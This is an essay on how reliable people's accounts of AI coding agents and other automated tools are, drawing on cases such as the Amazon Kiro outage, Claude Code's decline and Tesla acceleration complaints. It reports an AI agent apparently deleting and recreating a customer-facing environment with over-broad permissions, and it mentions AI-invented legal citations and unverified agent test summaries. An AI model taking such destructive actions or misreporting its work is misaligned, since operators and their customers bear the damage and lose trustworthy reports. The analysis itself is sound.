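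Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse and that losing the reasoning could harm long sessions. Cherny had good reason to dispute the proposed cause, but his reply did not mention the bug that was discarding reasoning by then. Anthropic's later explanation also leaves questions open. The earliest change it lists dates from 4 March, but Laurenzo had found a decline in February, and the list omits the February change that Cherny had named.

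The accusation of deliberate degradation is also harder to judge this time. Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it chose to make medium effort the default after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence with much less delay. It announced the change in a dialog box, but evidently not everyone took it in. One user on Hacker News learned of the change only after output quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work.

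Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company told her that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. A user who said in March, "They've made it think less to save computing power," would have been right about the default setting. The motive is unproven, since Anthropic says it made the change to shorten delays and because of users' own usage limits.

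Users who said that "Claude" had got worse were also vague about what had changed. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were grounded in real problems, but that the faults lay in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. Users can't easily tell the two apart. Outside measurements were not much clearer. Nolan cites two security firms. TrustedSec's chief executive said that it had measured a 47% drop in code quality, and Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks with the newest Claude model. Veracode's figures for two older Claude models were 51% and 50%, so they show hardly any decline.

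Both episodes became well documented because Anthropic found faults. Complaints don't lead to a postmortem when no fault is found, so these cases can't show how often users are right when they say a tool has got worse.

### Judging the noticing and the explaining separately

People need experience with the same tool on similar work to notice a change. Claude's regular users had that experience, and together they detected changes better than the company's tests did. The novices in Shome and colleagues' study had none, and many missed even a complete halt. Explaining a change requires knowledge of routing, default settings and discarded text, which daily use doesn't reveal. Similarly, pilots with more flying hours did not give better explanations.

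An operator's long experience is therefore a reason to take "it's been worse since Tuesday" seriously, but it adds little support for the explanation "because they're saving money". A manager who hears the first claim can ask which jobs went badly and how the same kind of job went before. For the second, the manager should ask what else changed on Tuesday and whether the operator was in a position to know the reason.

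## Blame, credit and disclosure: what shapes the account people give

After the bug fix, the developer could tell a colleague "It rewrote the settings" or "I let it rewrite the settings." Both are true and require the same sight, memory and understanding, but the first makes the agent responsible and the second makes the developer responsible. The fourth premise in the argument for believing operators is that they report candidly. But an operator can slant an account while getting every fact right, because it is hard to describe what a tool did without implying whose fault the result was.

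### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident with an automated system, responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator. A notice about Elish's work from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, says this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

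Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and their press coverage. John Naughton, in a newspaper column on his blog Memex, cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Air France pilots, and puts the safety driver of Uber's self-driving car in the same position.

The idea is mostly about blame from other people, but operators can also blame themselves. "I should have checked" is often true, and colleagues tend to respect it, but they learn almost nothing about the tool from it. If every developer on a team takes the blame for a different bad edit, the team may not notice that the agent keeps making the same mistake.

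Operators can also do the opposite and blame the tool, which can't dispute their account and which many people already distrust. A developer who approved the settings change with one careless keypress has an obvious reason to say the agent did it.

### Experiments on sharing blame and credit

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments about loan processing at a bank. Participants read that a two-member team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member had caused it. The human employee's teammate was an AI system for some participants and another person for others. In all four experiments, participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI.

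In the last experiment, with 601 participants, some imagined being the employee and others judged someone else.

| Who the participant judged | Teammate was an AI | Teammate was a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |
| Another employee | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |

The researchers say the effect is strong enough to counteract self-serving bias, people's tendency to excuse themselves. But the bias still appears in the table, where participants rated themselves about 8 points lower than another employee when the teammate was an AI, and about 10 points lower when it was a person. An AI teammate raised both ratings by a similar amount, so people judging their own work beside an AI were about as harsh as outsiders judging an all-human team.

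Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to autonomy. People think an AI works within limits others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. The experiments support this explanation over two alternatives, that an AI teammate threatens people's self-worth and that people see no mind in the AI. But participants only imagined a mistake, and their jobs were not at risk. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and every scenario involved a failure.

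A different scenario produced the opposite result. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a user and an AI system after the AI had chosen a harmful way to reach the user's goal. They rated the AI as more of a cause, more to blame and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1 for the user). When the human had chosen the means, the ratings reversed.

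The two results are consistent if people blame whoever seems to have had the choice. The bank scenarios did not specify who had it, so participants assumed that humans decide and machines carry out the decisions. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found across three studies with 628 people that participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

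Listeners usually have only the operator's account of who had the choice. An operator could describe the same edit as "It decided to rewrite the settings", which presents the AI as acting on its own, or as "it followed the instructions file I'd left in the project", which presents it as doing what it was told. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) examines wording like the first, which technology companies often use about their own products.

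Credit is less well studied. In the game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), two players succeeded or failed together, and each then divided the credit or blame between them. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by an average of 0.081, or about eight percentage points if the scores are shares of the whole. Language-model agents playing the same game showed a smaller difference of 0.031.

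People may be more generous to an AI partner. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that AI assistants that played an active part got more credit than blame, even though participants saw them mainly as tools. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, had 321 people judge good and bad outcomes of decisions shared with an AI, either as the person involved or as an observer. Participants tended to hold the AI more responsible than the person. The bank experiments compared a person working alongside an AI with a person working alongside a colleague, so these findings don't contradict them.

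So the experiments don't support a simple rule that operators keep the credit and pass on the blame. Their participants also had nothing at stake, unlike the people in the next three cases.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's replies. Amazon also published a rebuttal.

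| Question | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role caused the interruption |
| How serious was it? | A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours | It affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers enquired about it |
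| What was to blame? | The engineers let the agent work "without intervention" | "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" |
| Was there a second incident? | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The two sides disagree more about how to describe the events than about what happened. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was running, and told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro did delete the environment using permissions that the engineer should not have had, tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption, and a more cautious agent might have too. Amazon blamed the permissions and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The permissions may have allowed an engineer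 to delete the environment by hand, but that does not show that the engineer would have decided to do so.

"User error" also leaves unclear whether the user was the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the role. Only the first would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro asked on that occasion or whether anyone approved the deletion. Kiro's action log and the access settings could answer both questions. Amazon hasn't published its internal review of the incident.

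Both sides also have motives. Amazon sells Kiro. The employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't tell whether they were protecting colleagues or objecting to the company's push to use AI. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

An incident database later described the dispute in a way that matches neither side's account. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry, states that Kiro "made unauthorized changes". But the Financial Times' sources said that engineers had allowed the changes, and Amazon complained that the permissions were too broad.

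A month later Amazon faced a similar dispute over outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that someone deleted the phrase before a staff meeting about the outages. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the tools from blame. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It nevertheless says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI".

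### Who discovered the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), says Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Reuters made the weaker claim that Claude helped discover the system, in a story that Deccan Chronicle published as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

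Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* gives Anthropic's account of the work. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short repeated stretches of DNA beside the genes for a known enzyme and a protein of unknown function. The company's researchers gave the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments. The company's post also says that its team trains Claude in biology, a considerable human contribution even though it came before the search.

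Four days later the New York Times published a challenge, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the system for four years, had been sharing its research with Claude, and recognised its own work in the new finding. Anthropic denied that its result came from the group.

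Both accounts could be sincere. Mestre knows what his group typed into Claude, but can't see whether any of it reached the agents that did the search. Anthropic can check the agents' logs to see whether an agent opened a document about the system, but not to see what the model had absorbed in training. To settle that, someone would need to know whether the group's conversations were in the training data, and whether a model trained without them could find the same system. Two teams can also find the same thing independently, since anyone could search the DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

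People in the source-memory experiment made mistakes about where an idea came from, and here the answer to that question decides who gets the scientific credit. Mestre could lose priority for four years of work. Anthropic was introducing a new research group and had reason to describe Claude's part as large. Unlike Amazon, it wanted people to attribute the result to its tool.

Some of Anthropic's statements narrow the claim. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company said that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, and that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the surrounding features. Dated notes and drafts from Mestre's group could show whether it had recognised them earlier.

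### A lawyer's explanation in court

Courts can demand the evidence that outsiders lacked in the other two cases. In February 2025, lawyers for MyPillow founder Mike Lindell filed a brief in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, with nearly 30 defective citations, some to cases that do not exist. At a hearing, the lead lawyer either would not explain the errors or suggested that the document was a draft. He admitted using generative AI only when the judge, Nina Wang, asked him directly.

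The lawyers then said they had filed an earlier draft by mistake, which would have made the error a clerical slip instead of a failure to check the AI's work. In July 2025 Wang rejected this explanation because the lawyers had contradicted themselves and had no corroborating evidence, and fined them $3,000 each.

Judge Wang could test the lawyers' account of their own conduct, even though nobody could test an account of how the AI came to invent cases. Anyone could look up the citations, and she could check the lawyers' claim that they had filed the wrong draft against files and dates. Her ruling doesn't prove that no other draft existed, but if the lawyers had filed the wrong document, they should have been able to show it easily.

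The lawyers also had more to lose by being candid than a developer usually does. Courts punish carelessness and bad faith more severely than honest slips, so the lawyers had most reason to give the least damaging explanation.

### What reporting rules can change

Aviation has a scheme that makes it less risky to be candid. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can use it to report unsafe events. NASA removes details that would identify them, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may still record it, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten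 days and has no recent record of other violations.

The reports go to NASA, which cannot take away a pilot's licence. A pilot who has flown through an assigned altitude also gains something by filing a report. Without the scheme, that pilot might be safest saying nothing and hoping nobody noticed.

The same protection distorts which events people report. Pilots who think a controller saw their mistake have the most to gain from reporting it, so the collection probably overrepresents violations that someone could have detected. NASA warns that it has not verified the reports and that they can't show how often events happen.

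An employer could offer developers similar terms for unexpected actions by agents. It would need to decide who receives the reports, since a manager who chose the tool would be poorly placed to fill NASA's role. Amazon says it reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers, through a process called Correction of Error. Such reviews can be frank, but the employer knows who wrote them. The terms would also have to cover inadvertent lapses, such as approving a deletion without reading the request, because developers are most tempted to leave those out.

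### What an employee risks by mentioning AI

Employees have to mention using an AI tool before anyone can ask what it did. In 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, participants trusted people less if those people disclosed using AI. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Employees therefore have a reason to stay quiet unless they expect to be found out, in which case they would do better to disclose it themselves.

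In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI at work said that they had hidden it. This self-reported figure is probably too low, since some people who hide their use from colleagues will also hide it from a survey. The finding fits the stigma that most of the workers in Anthropic's interviews described.

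Some workplaces encourage people to overstate their AI use. If a company counts weekly AI users, a developer has a reason to mention a tool that contributed very little. The same developer might tell a manager that the agent saved a day and tell a colleague that they had barely used it.

Hiding AI use also skews what an organisation learns about its tools. Successful work passes for the employee's own, but if something goes wrong, an investigation may reveal the tool's role, or the employee may mention it to share the blame. An organisation that punishes disclosure could therefore hear disproportionately about failures, or about successes if it rewards disclosure.

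### Allowing for motive

An account from someone with a stake in the matter can still be useful if the listener knows which way the speaker is biased and allows for it.

Suppose that developers on a team know of a fault in 50 of the agent's last 100 fixes. Their manager is keen on the agent, so they mention the fault in only 20 of those cases and say "it's fine" in the other 30. They also say "it's fine" about the 50 sound fixes, and they never invent faults. The manager hears "it's fine" 80 times, and it is true 62.5% of the time, slightly better than the 50% the manager would have assumed without asking. The developers' reluctance to report faults makes "it's fine" less reliable, but the manager can still be certain of any fault they do report. The manager would learn nothing only if the developers said "it's fine" every time.

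US federal courts apply the same reasoning when they make an exception to their general exclusion of second-hand statements. They admit some statements by people who can't testify, if the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. In the Amazon case, the most credible statements are therefore the company's admissions that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that it introduced mandatory peer review afterwards. The Decoder thinks the new safeguards fit poorly with the claim of user error. Peer review also catches human mistakes, so the safeguards don't refute that claim, but they do suggest that Amazon thought one engineer with one tool should not have been able to make such a change.

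This method depends on judging the speaker's interests correctly. The manager's calculations also assume that developers never invent faults, which would be a bad assumption about a team that wanted to get rid of the agent. Accepting blame isn't always against the speaker's interest either. In a company committed to its AI tools, "I should have checked" may be safer to say than "this tool isn't good enough", and the bank experiments suggest that people working with an AI readily take on more responsibility than the facts require. "I should have checked" is also safer for the speaker than "I approved the deletion at 3:14 without reading it", which is a specific claim the listener can check.

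## What an operator's account can establish, alone and beside a record

It makes more sense to weigh the claims in an operator's account one at a time, because the same operator can be the best available source on one claim and a poor source on another. People tend to accept or reject the account as a whole.

| Kind of claim | What the operator is well placed to know | Usual error and its direction | Record that checks it |
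|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool did | The request, the result they opened and any steps they watched | Leaves out steps nobody watched. Anything repeated from the agent's summary may lean towards the agent's plan | Action log, version history, a fresh run of the tests |
| Who did which part | The goal they chose and, for a while, what they typed | Credit for an idea drifts towards whoever wrote it up | Full transcript, dated notes and drafts |
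| Why the tool acted as it did | The setting and anything unusual about the job | Names a cause the operator already knows about, or a human motive. No fixed direction | The agent's instructions and files, and repeat runs with one of them changed |
| How much the tool helped | Which jobs they now hand over and how tiring the work felt | Too high in the one trial that measured it. Unknown for current tools | Timings of comparable jobs with and without the tool |

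The evidence for these entries is uneven. For credit, it comes from a single experiment with short texts; for causes, mostly from pilots and chatbot users; and for time saved, from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. Incentives can also bias an operator's claims about any of these in either direction.

A listener who knows the direction of an error can allow for it. Accounts of what a tool did mostly err by omission, so a colleague should hear "it changed two files" as "at least two", and should not assume that the agent left the settings file alone because the account doesn't mention it. When a developer says "I found the bug", it helps to ask who made the edit. Explanations are harder to correct because their errors have no usual direction. Estimates of time saved are also hard to correct, because nobody knows how large the error is with today's tools.

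### How much an account should change a listener's mind

A claim is evidence only to the extent that the operator would probably have said something else if it were false. Probability theory expresses this as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the claim if it is true divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. The listener multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

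The numbers in this example are invented. A colleague at first thinks the tests are as likely to pass as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The developer says "the tests pass" in 90% of cases where they do and in 30% of cases where they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Then a second, equally reliable developer says the same thing.

| What the colleague has heard | Odds that the tests pass | Probability |
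|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One account | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| A second account from someone who checked separately | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| A second account from someone who only read the same agent summary | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

In the last row, both developers are repeating the agent's closing message. Given that message, the second developer would say "the tests pass" whether or not they did, so the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If five developers all repeated the message and the colleague mistook them for independent witnesses, the colleague would calculate odds of 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996, when the correct probability would still be 0.75.

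Two people can also make the same mistake without speaking to each other, for example by running the same generic check that could not have revealed the fault. Independence here means that one person's error doesn't make the other's more likely. Many cases fall between the last two rows. For instance, someone who read the summary and opened one of the changed files adds a little evidence.

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for operators' accounts, so the example doesn't show how far a manager should trust a particular developer. It does show that the ratio applies to the claim rather than to the person. A developer who ran the tests gives strong evidence that they pass, but if the same developer would blame "confusion" for any odd edit, that explanation has a ratio close to 1.

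### What nine users could tell about an agent's memory

Some faults produce almost nothing that users could notice. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) examined such a case with Lita, a companion agent that starts conversations and makes claims about itself, such as that its users have changed it. They built Lita and ran it for about a month on the workplace chat service Slack with nine IT consultants from their own company. They then compared the users' questionnaire answers with the source code and the write logs, which recorded everything the software had stored in memory.

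Lita's memory had three lasting layers, which held facts about each user, observations of each user's habits, and Lita's notes about itself. In the last two, the software was supposed to raise an old entry's confidence value when a new entry matched it. To find matches, it split each entry at the spaces and looked for at least three shared words. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and could never find a match. Across 586 entries in the two layers, confidence never moved from its starting value.

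The fault also affected which entries the software deleted. When a store was full, the software was meant to delete the entry with the lowest confidence, but all the entries had the same confidence, so it deleted the oldest. It could keep at most 12 observations about each person. It kept 12 of 61 about the person who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 about the person who talked least.

Ikeda and Ishikawa marked each claim about Lita as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Ratings here are percentages of the scale, so 50% is the midpoint.

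| Claim about Lita | Users' rating | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sensitive to sound | 72% | Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages it started and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| It remembered earlier conversations | 67% | All 253 stored facts survived, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| It understood my interests | 50% | The software discarded 73.6% of its observations about users and never gained confidence in any | Accumulation contradicted, understanding by other routes unresolved |
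| Conversations with everyone changed it | 1 of 9 agreed | The step meant to consolidate its notes about itself never ran | Consolidation contradicted, change by other routes unresolved |

The nine users therefore rated Lita's memory at or above the midpoint although two of its three layers had never run their accumulation step. No rating was plainly wrong. The layer that stored facts worked, so their rating for remembering was reasonable, and the software still used the 26.4% of observations that it kept, which fits a middling rating for understanding their interests. But the ratings gave no sign of the fault, and the builders had missed it too. Ikeda used Lita's notes about itself to write part of the questionnaire four months before the audit revealed that the layer holding those notes had never accumulated anything.

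Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check claims about an agent when the evidence is in its visible behaviour or in their own experience. Anyone can notice that Lita keeps mentioning sounds, and users can judge whether they feel understood. When the evidence is in the agent's internal workings, users see individual successes and failures but not their causes. They notice when Lita recalls a detail from last week, but nothing on screen shows when it discards an observation. The researchers suggest that successful recall then leads users to trust parts of the memory they can't see.

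The principle is sensible, but the study is too small to establish it. The nine users were the researchers' colleagues, and seven had sessions under five minutes. They answered anonymously, so the researchers could not compare anyone's ratings with that person's logs. The users may have rejected the claim that they had changed Lita because they barely knew it. The researchers acknowledge this explanation and don't claim to have ruled it out. They also present the spread of credit as their interpretation of the pattern, since they didn't ask users how they pictured the memory.

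Lita's users could list what it currently remembered but could not see what it had discarded, whereas a developer can usually open a coding agent's action log. Much of the evidence about what the agent did is therefore available to the operator, even if few operators look at it. People's own experience doesn't guarantee a correct judgement either. The developers in METR's first trial knew how working with AI had felt, but still misjudged its effect on their speed.

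### When the car's data contradicted the driver

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had hundreds of accounts that it could partly check. In December 2019 Brian Sparks petitioned it to recall Tesla cars because of sudden unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up although the driver believes they haven't asked it to. Sparks cited 232 complaints, 203 of which reported crashes, and argued that so many complaints indicated a severe and systemic malfunction.

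NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) explains why the agency refused the petition. Investigators added 14 complaints and reviewed 217 crashes. They had data from the car's event recorder, Tesla's logs or video for 118 of these. No data was available for 80, and the agency didn't obtain data for the other 19. Investigators judged that six of the 217 crashes were unrelated to sudden acceleration, and at least three of those six were among the 118, so the finding rests on 114 or 115 crashes.

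In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with log data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90%, the driver hadn't braked, and in the rest braking began less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. Its closing summary, *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021), limits this conclusion to "every instance in which event data was available". The longer notice's conclusion omits that limit and attributes the crashes in the complaints generally to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The other 96 or 97 crashes may well have had the same cause, but NHTSA had no vehicle data for them.

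The number of complaints could not have settled the question, because a driver who presses the wrong pedal and a driver whose car malfunctions will both say "I was braking and it shot forward". Their accounts are good evidence that the car surged, but the likelihood ratio between the two causes is close to 1. Two hundred such accounts leave the odds between the causes about the same as one account does.

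In one crash, investigators could check the driver's account almost second by second. The driver said that the car stopped outside the garage, then surged while the driver waited for the door to open fully. Video from the car's front camera shows that the car never stopped moving and that the garage doors stayed closed. The surge was real, but the log shows that it happened during the turn into the driveway, when the accelerator went from 0% to 88% in about a second. The driver then released it and braked, about 0.4 seconds before the car hit the wall. The driver wasn't necessarily lying, since a person who intended to stop and wait for the door could easily remember having done so.

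Another owner parked on a sloping driveway, got out and watched the car move down to the street. This happened three times in half an hour. The owner's complaint said the front wheels "were receiving power". Sparks correctly cited it as the first complaint in which nobody could accuse the driver of pressing the accelerator. But the log showed the car was off and the motors were producing no torque. There was fresh snow on the driveway, and the agency thought the car had most likely slid. The owner accurately reported that the car moved, but stated a cause with the same confidence.

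In one of the six excluded crashes, a Tesla with its adaptive cruise control on had stopped behind another vehicle at a red light and then moved unexpectedly. The agency didn't count this as sudden unintended acceleration, but the driver may have been right that the car moved by itself. The agency's finding about the wrong pedal is therefore not a reason to dismiss later drivers who report something odd.

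### Faults in the record

Records can be wrong too. In the garage crash, the event recorder missed the late braking that the log showed. Event recorder reports for the Model 3 also reversed the sign of the acceleration data, so they showed a car slowing down when it was speeding up. Ronald Belt, an outside researcher, used the reversed data to argue that a faulty switch had made the brake pedal act like an accelerator. NHTSA noticed that the acceleration figures conflicted with the recorded speed, and Tesla confirmed the error.

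Belt based his earlier theory on a secondhand description of one driver's log, which he treated as if it were the log itself. A Tesla engineer described the log over the phone, the driver passed the description on, and Belt drew a graph from it. The graph showed the pedal signal jumping instantly up and down, which he thought no foot could produce. The agency replied that the log samples the pedal only once a second and so could not have recorded that shape.

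A log also can't rule out a fault in the instrument that supplies its data. If an electrical fault imitated the pedal signal, the log would show a pressed pedal. The agency therefore also relied on the pedal's design, which has two independent sensors and a separate processor that compares them and cuts power if they disagree. Investigators requested service histories for 204 of the cars as well, and found faults in the relevant parts in only two, neither of which explained a surge. Another petition, opened by the agency in 2023, asks it to reconsider based on a different electrical theory. That petition was still unresolved in March 2026, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026).

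### What logs leave out

The investigators needed the drivers' statements even in the cases that the data settled. A log can show that a driver pressed the accelerator almost to the floor, but not that the driver meant to brake, which the agency learned from the statements.

An agent's action log has similar gaps, including the operator's purpose. Suppose an agent deletes 300 lines of code. The log would look the same whether the developer wanted to remove an old feature or had asked for a small correction that the agent misunderstood. The request usually helps clarify the purpose, but people write short requests that leave out what they already know.

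Some instructions never reach the tool, such as a team's agreement to leave the settings file alone until after a release. The developer may also have given one agent an instruction and forgotten to give it to another.

A log can show every failed attempt within a session, but abandoned work is easy to misread. A session that ends halfway looks much the same whether the developer finished the job by hand, gave up on it or took a break, and the language model that METR used to estimate time savings tended to misread such sessions. The log also doesn't show how people used the result, and a script's quality may not indicate whether the developer kept it for a year or threw it away the next morning.

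People can only look up what someone thought worth recording. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000, which happened after a worn screw mechanism in the aircraft's tail failed. Mechanics measured the wear at intervals, but nobody required them to keep the figures and the manufacturer had shown no interest in them, so the airline had no record of the gradual change. Investigators learned about some of the working conditions only by asking. The mechanic who had last greased the part told them he wore a head lamp at night so that he could see while keeping both hands free.

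Dekker's example also shows that people leave routine difficulties out of their accounts when nobody asks. The mechanics worked through small panels, in the dark and sometimes in the rain, but did not report this because it was what they always did. Dekker argues that they would not have reported it even if they had felt completely safe from punishment. Developers who restart an agent five times every morning may likewise never mention it. A manager who asks "Did anything go wrong?" probably won't hear about the restarts, but one who asks "What do you have to do every time?" might.

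### Whether accuracy is the right test

Some safety researchers would object to marking accounts right or wrong, because they see an account as showing how events made sense to the person involved. Many of them draw on the sensemaking work of Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who held that people trying to understand events look for plausibility more than accuracy. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes him as saying that in inexplicable times "we need 'an' explanation, not 'the' explanation".

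Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) argue in *The complexity of failure* that an organisation using complicated technology is a complex system, in which outcomes come from many interacting parts and nobody can see the whole. The system also changes after an accident, so investigators never examine the one that produced it. Investigators have to choose which events to include in their sequence, and their background and purposes affect the choice. They therefore can't uncover the one true story. If two people give different accounts, the paper argues, we should not assume that one is right and the other wrong, and an investigation can learn more by keeping both.

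To show that official accounts can be narrow, they cite an analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006, in which 96% of the findings attributed the accident largely to the flight crew and 81% attributed it only to people. If investigators nearly always reach the same kind of answer, their method may be part of the reason.

The Tesla petitions show where this argument has force. In 2023 Costas Lakafossis asked for another recall. He accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, but blamed the controls. Teslas slow down when the driver releases the accelerator, so people can drive mostly with one pedal, and he thought this made mistakes more likely. NHTSA refused, noting in *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) that it had found only a handful of relevant collisions and that most makers of electric cars use one-pedal driving. But a feature can be common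 and still encourage mistakes. A log of which pedal the driver pressed doesn't settle whether to call the cause driver error or confusing design.

The argument is much weaker when the question is which pedal the driver pressed. The driver's foot was either on the accelerator or not, and the garage door either opened or stayed closed. Dekker and colleagues themselves say that some descriptions are better than others, although they judge descriptions by their usefulness to an audience, not by how well they match the facts. But an audience that wants to know whether the tests pass can't use a false answer, however reasonable it seemed to the person who gave it. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about what happened and the other about how it looked to someone who was there.

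What an account needs to get right depends on how it will be used. A colleague about to merge code needs an accurate and complete account of what the agent changed. A manager buying a tool needs an accurate estimate of its effect, which operators usually can't supply. Someone redesigning the agent's screen needs to know what users thought was happening, and a mistaken account is just as useful for that as a correct one. The novices who thought Operator was telling them to make their own slides were wrong about the agent, but their accounts were strong evidence that the label "take over" was confusing.

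An incident review needs both the records and the operator's account. Reviewers can take the sequence of events from the records and ask the operator what they saw and expected at each point. It is probably best to ask before showing the operator the log. Dekker and colleagues point out that past events look different once people know the outcome, and an operator who has just read the log may struggle to separate what they knew at the time from what they have learned since. If the review could lead to a punishment, the reviewers should also explain why they chose one cause over another, because a log alone cannot settle that choice.

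### Keeping a better account

Operators can make their accounts easier to weigh without becoming experts on AI. The developer from the bug fix could have told their colleague:

> The tool changed the date parser and the settings file. I read only the first change. I suggested the date parsing, but I don't know why it touched the settings. According to its summary, the tests pass, but I haven't run them. The work felt quick, but I didn't time it.

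This account takes a few seconds longer to give, but it separates what the developer saw from what the agent wrote and doesn't offer a cause the developer can't support. The colleague knows to run the tests and read the settings file. No study described here has tested whether people who speak this way give more accurate accounts, but the studies do show which mistakes the habit would prevent.

Marking relayed claims is probably the easiest improvement, because it can take just three words, "its summary says". People may need reminding to do it, since text from an AI tool can easily start to feel like their own answer. One of Lita's users answered a free-text question with an analysis of their logs written by another company's language model. Ikeda and Ishikawa reported this but did not treat the text as the user's testimony, a distinction they could make only because they knew where the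 text came from.

Keeping observations apart from explanations would have helped the owner of the car on the snowy driveway. "It moved down the drive after I got out" was true and useful, but "The front wheels were receiving power" was a claim about the cause, and the log contradicted it. An incident form can separate the two with one box for "What did you see?" and another for "What do you think caused it?", where "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Explanations still belong on the form, because someone can use a guess such as "it may have followed the old instructions file" to choose which repeat run to try first.

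Operators should make notes while they work, or at least before the end of the day. In the experiment with chatbot ideas, people had forgotten the source of most ideas a week later but were still confident about where they came from. Notes are most useful for what the software doesn't log, such as a hint from a colleague, a spoken instruction, an attempt the developer gave up on or what happened to the result. A line like "Priya thinks it's the date parsing" takes a moment to write and may be the only record of whose idea it was.

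Some claims, such as "saved a day", are still guesses even if the developer writes them down the same afternoon. Teams that need that figure have to time some comparable jobs done without the tool.
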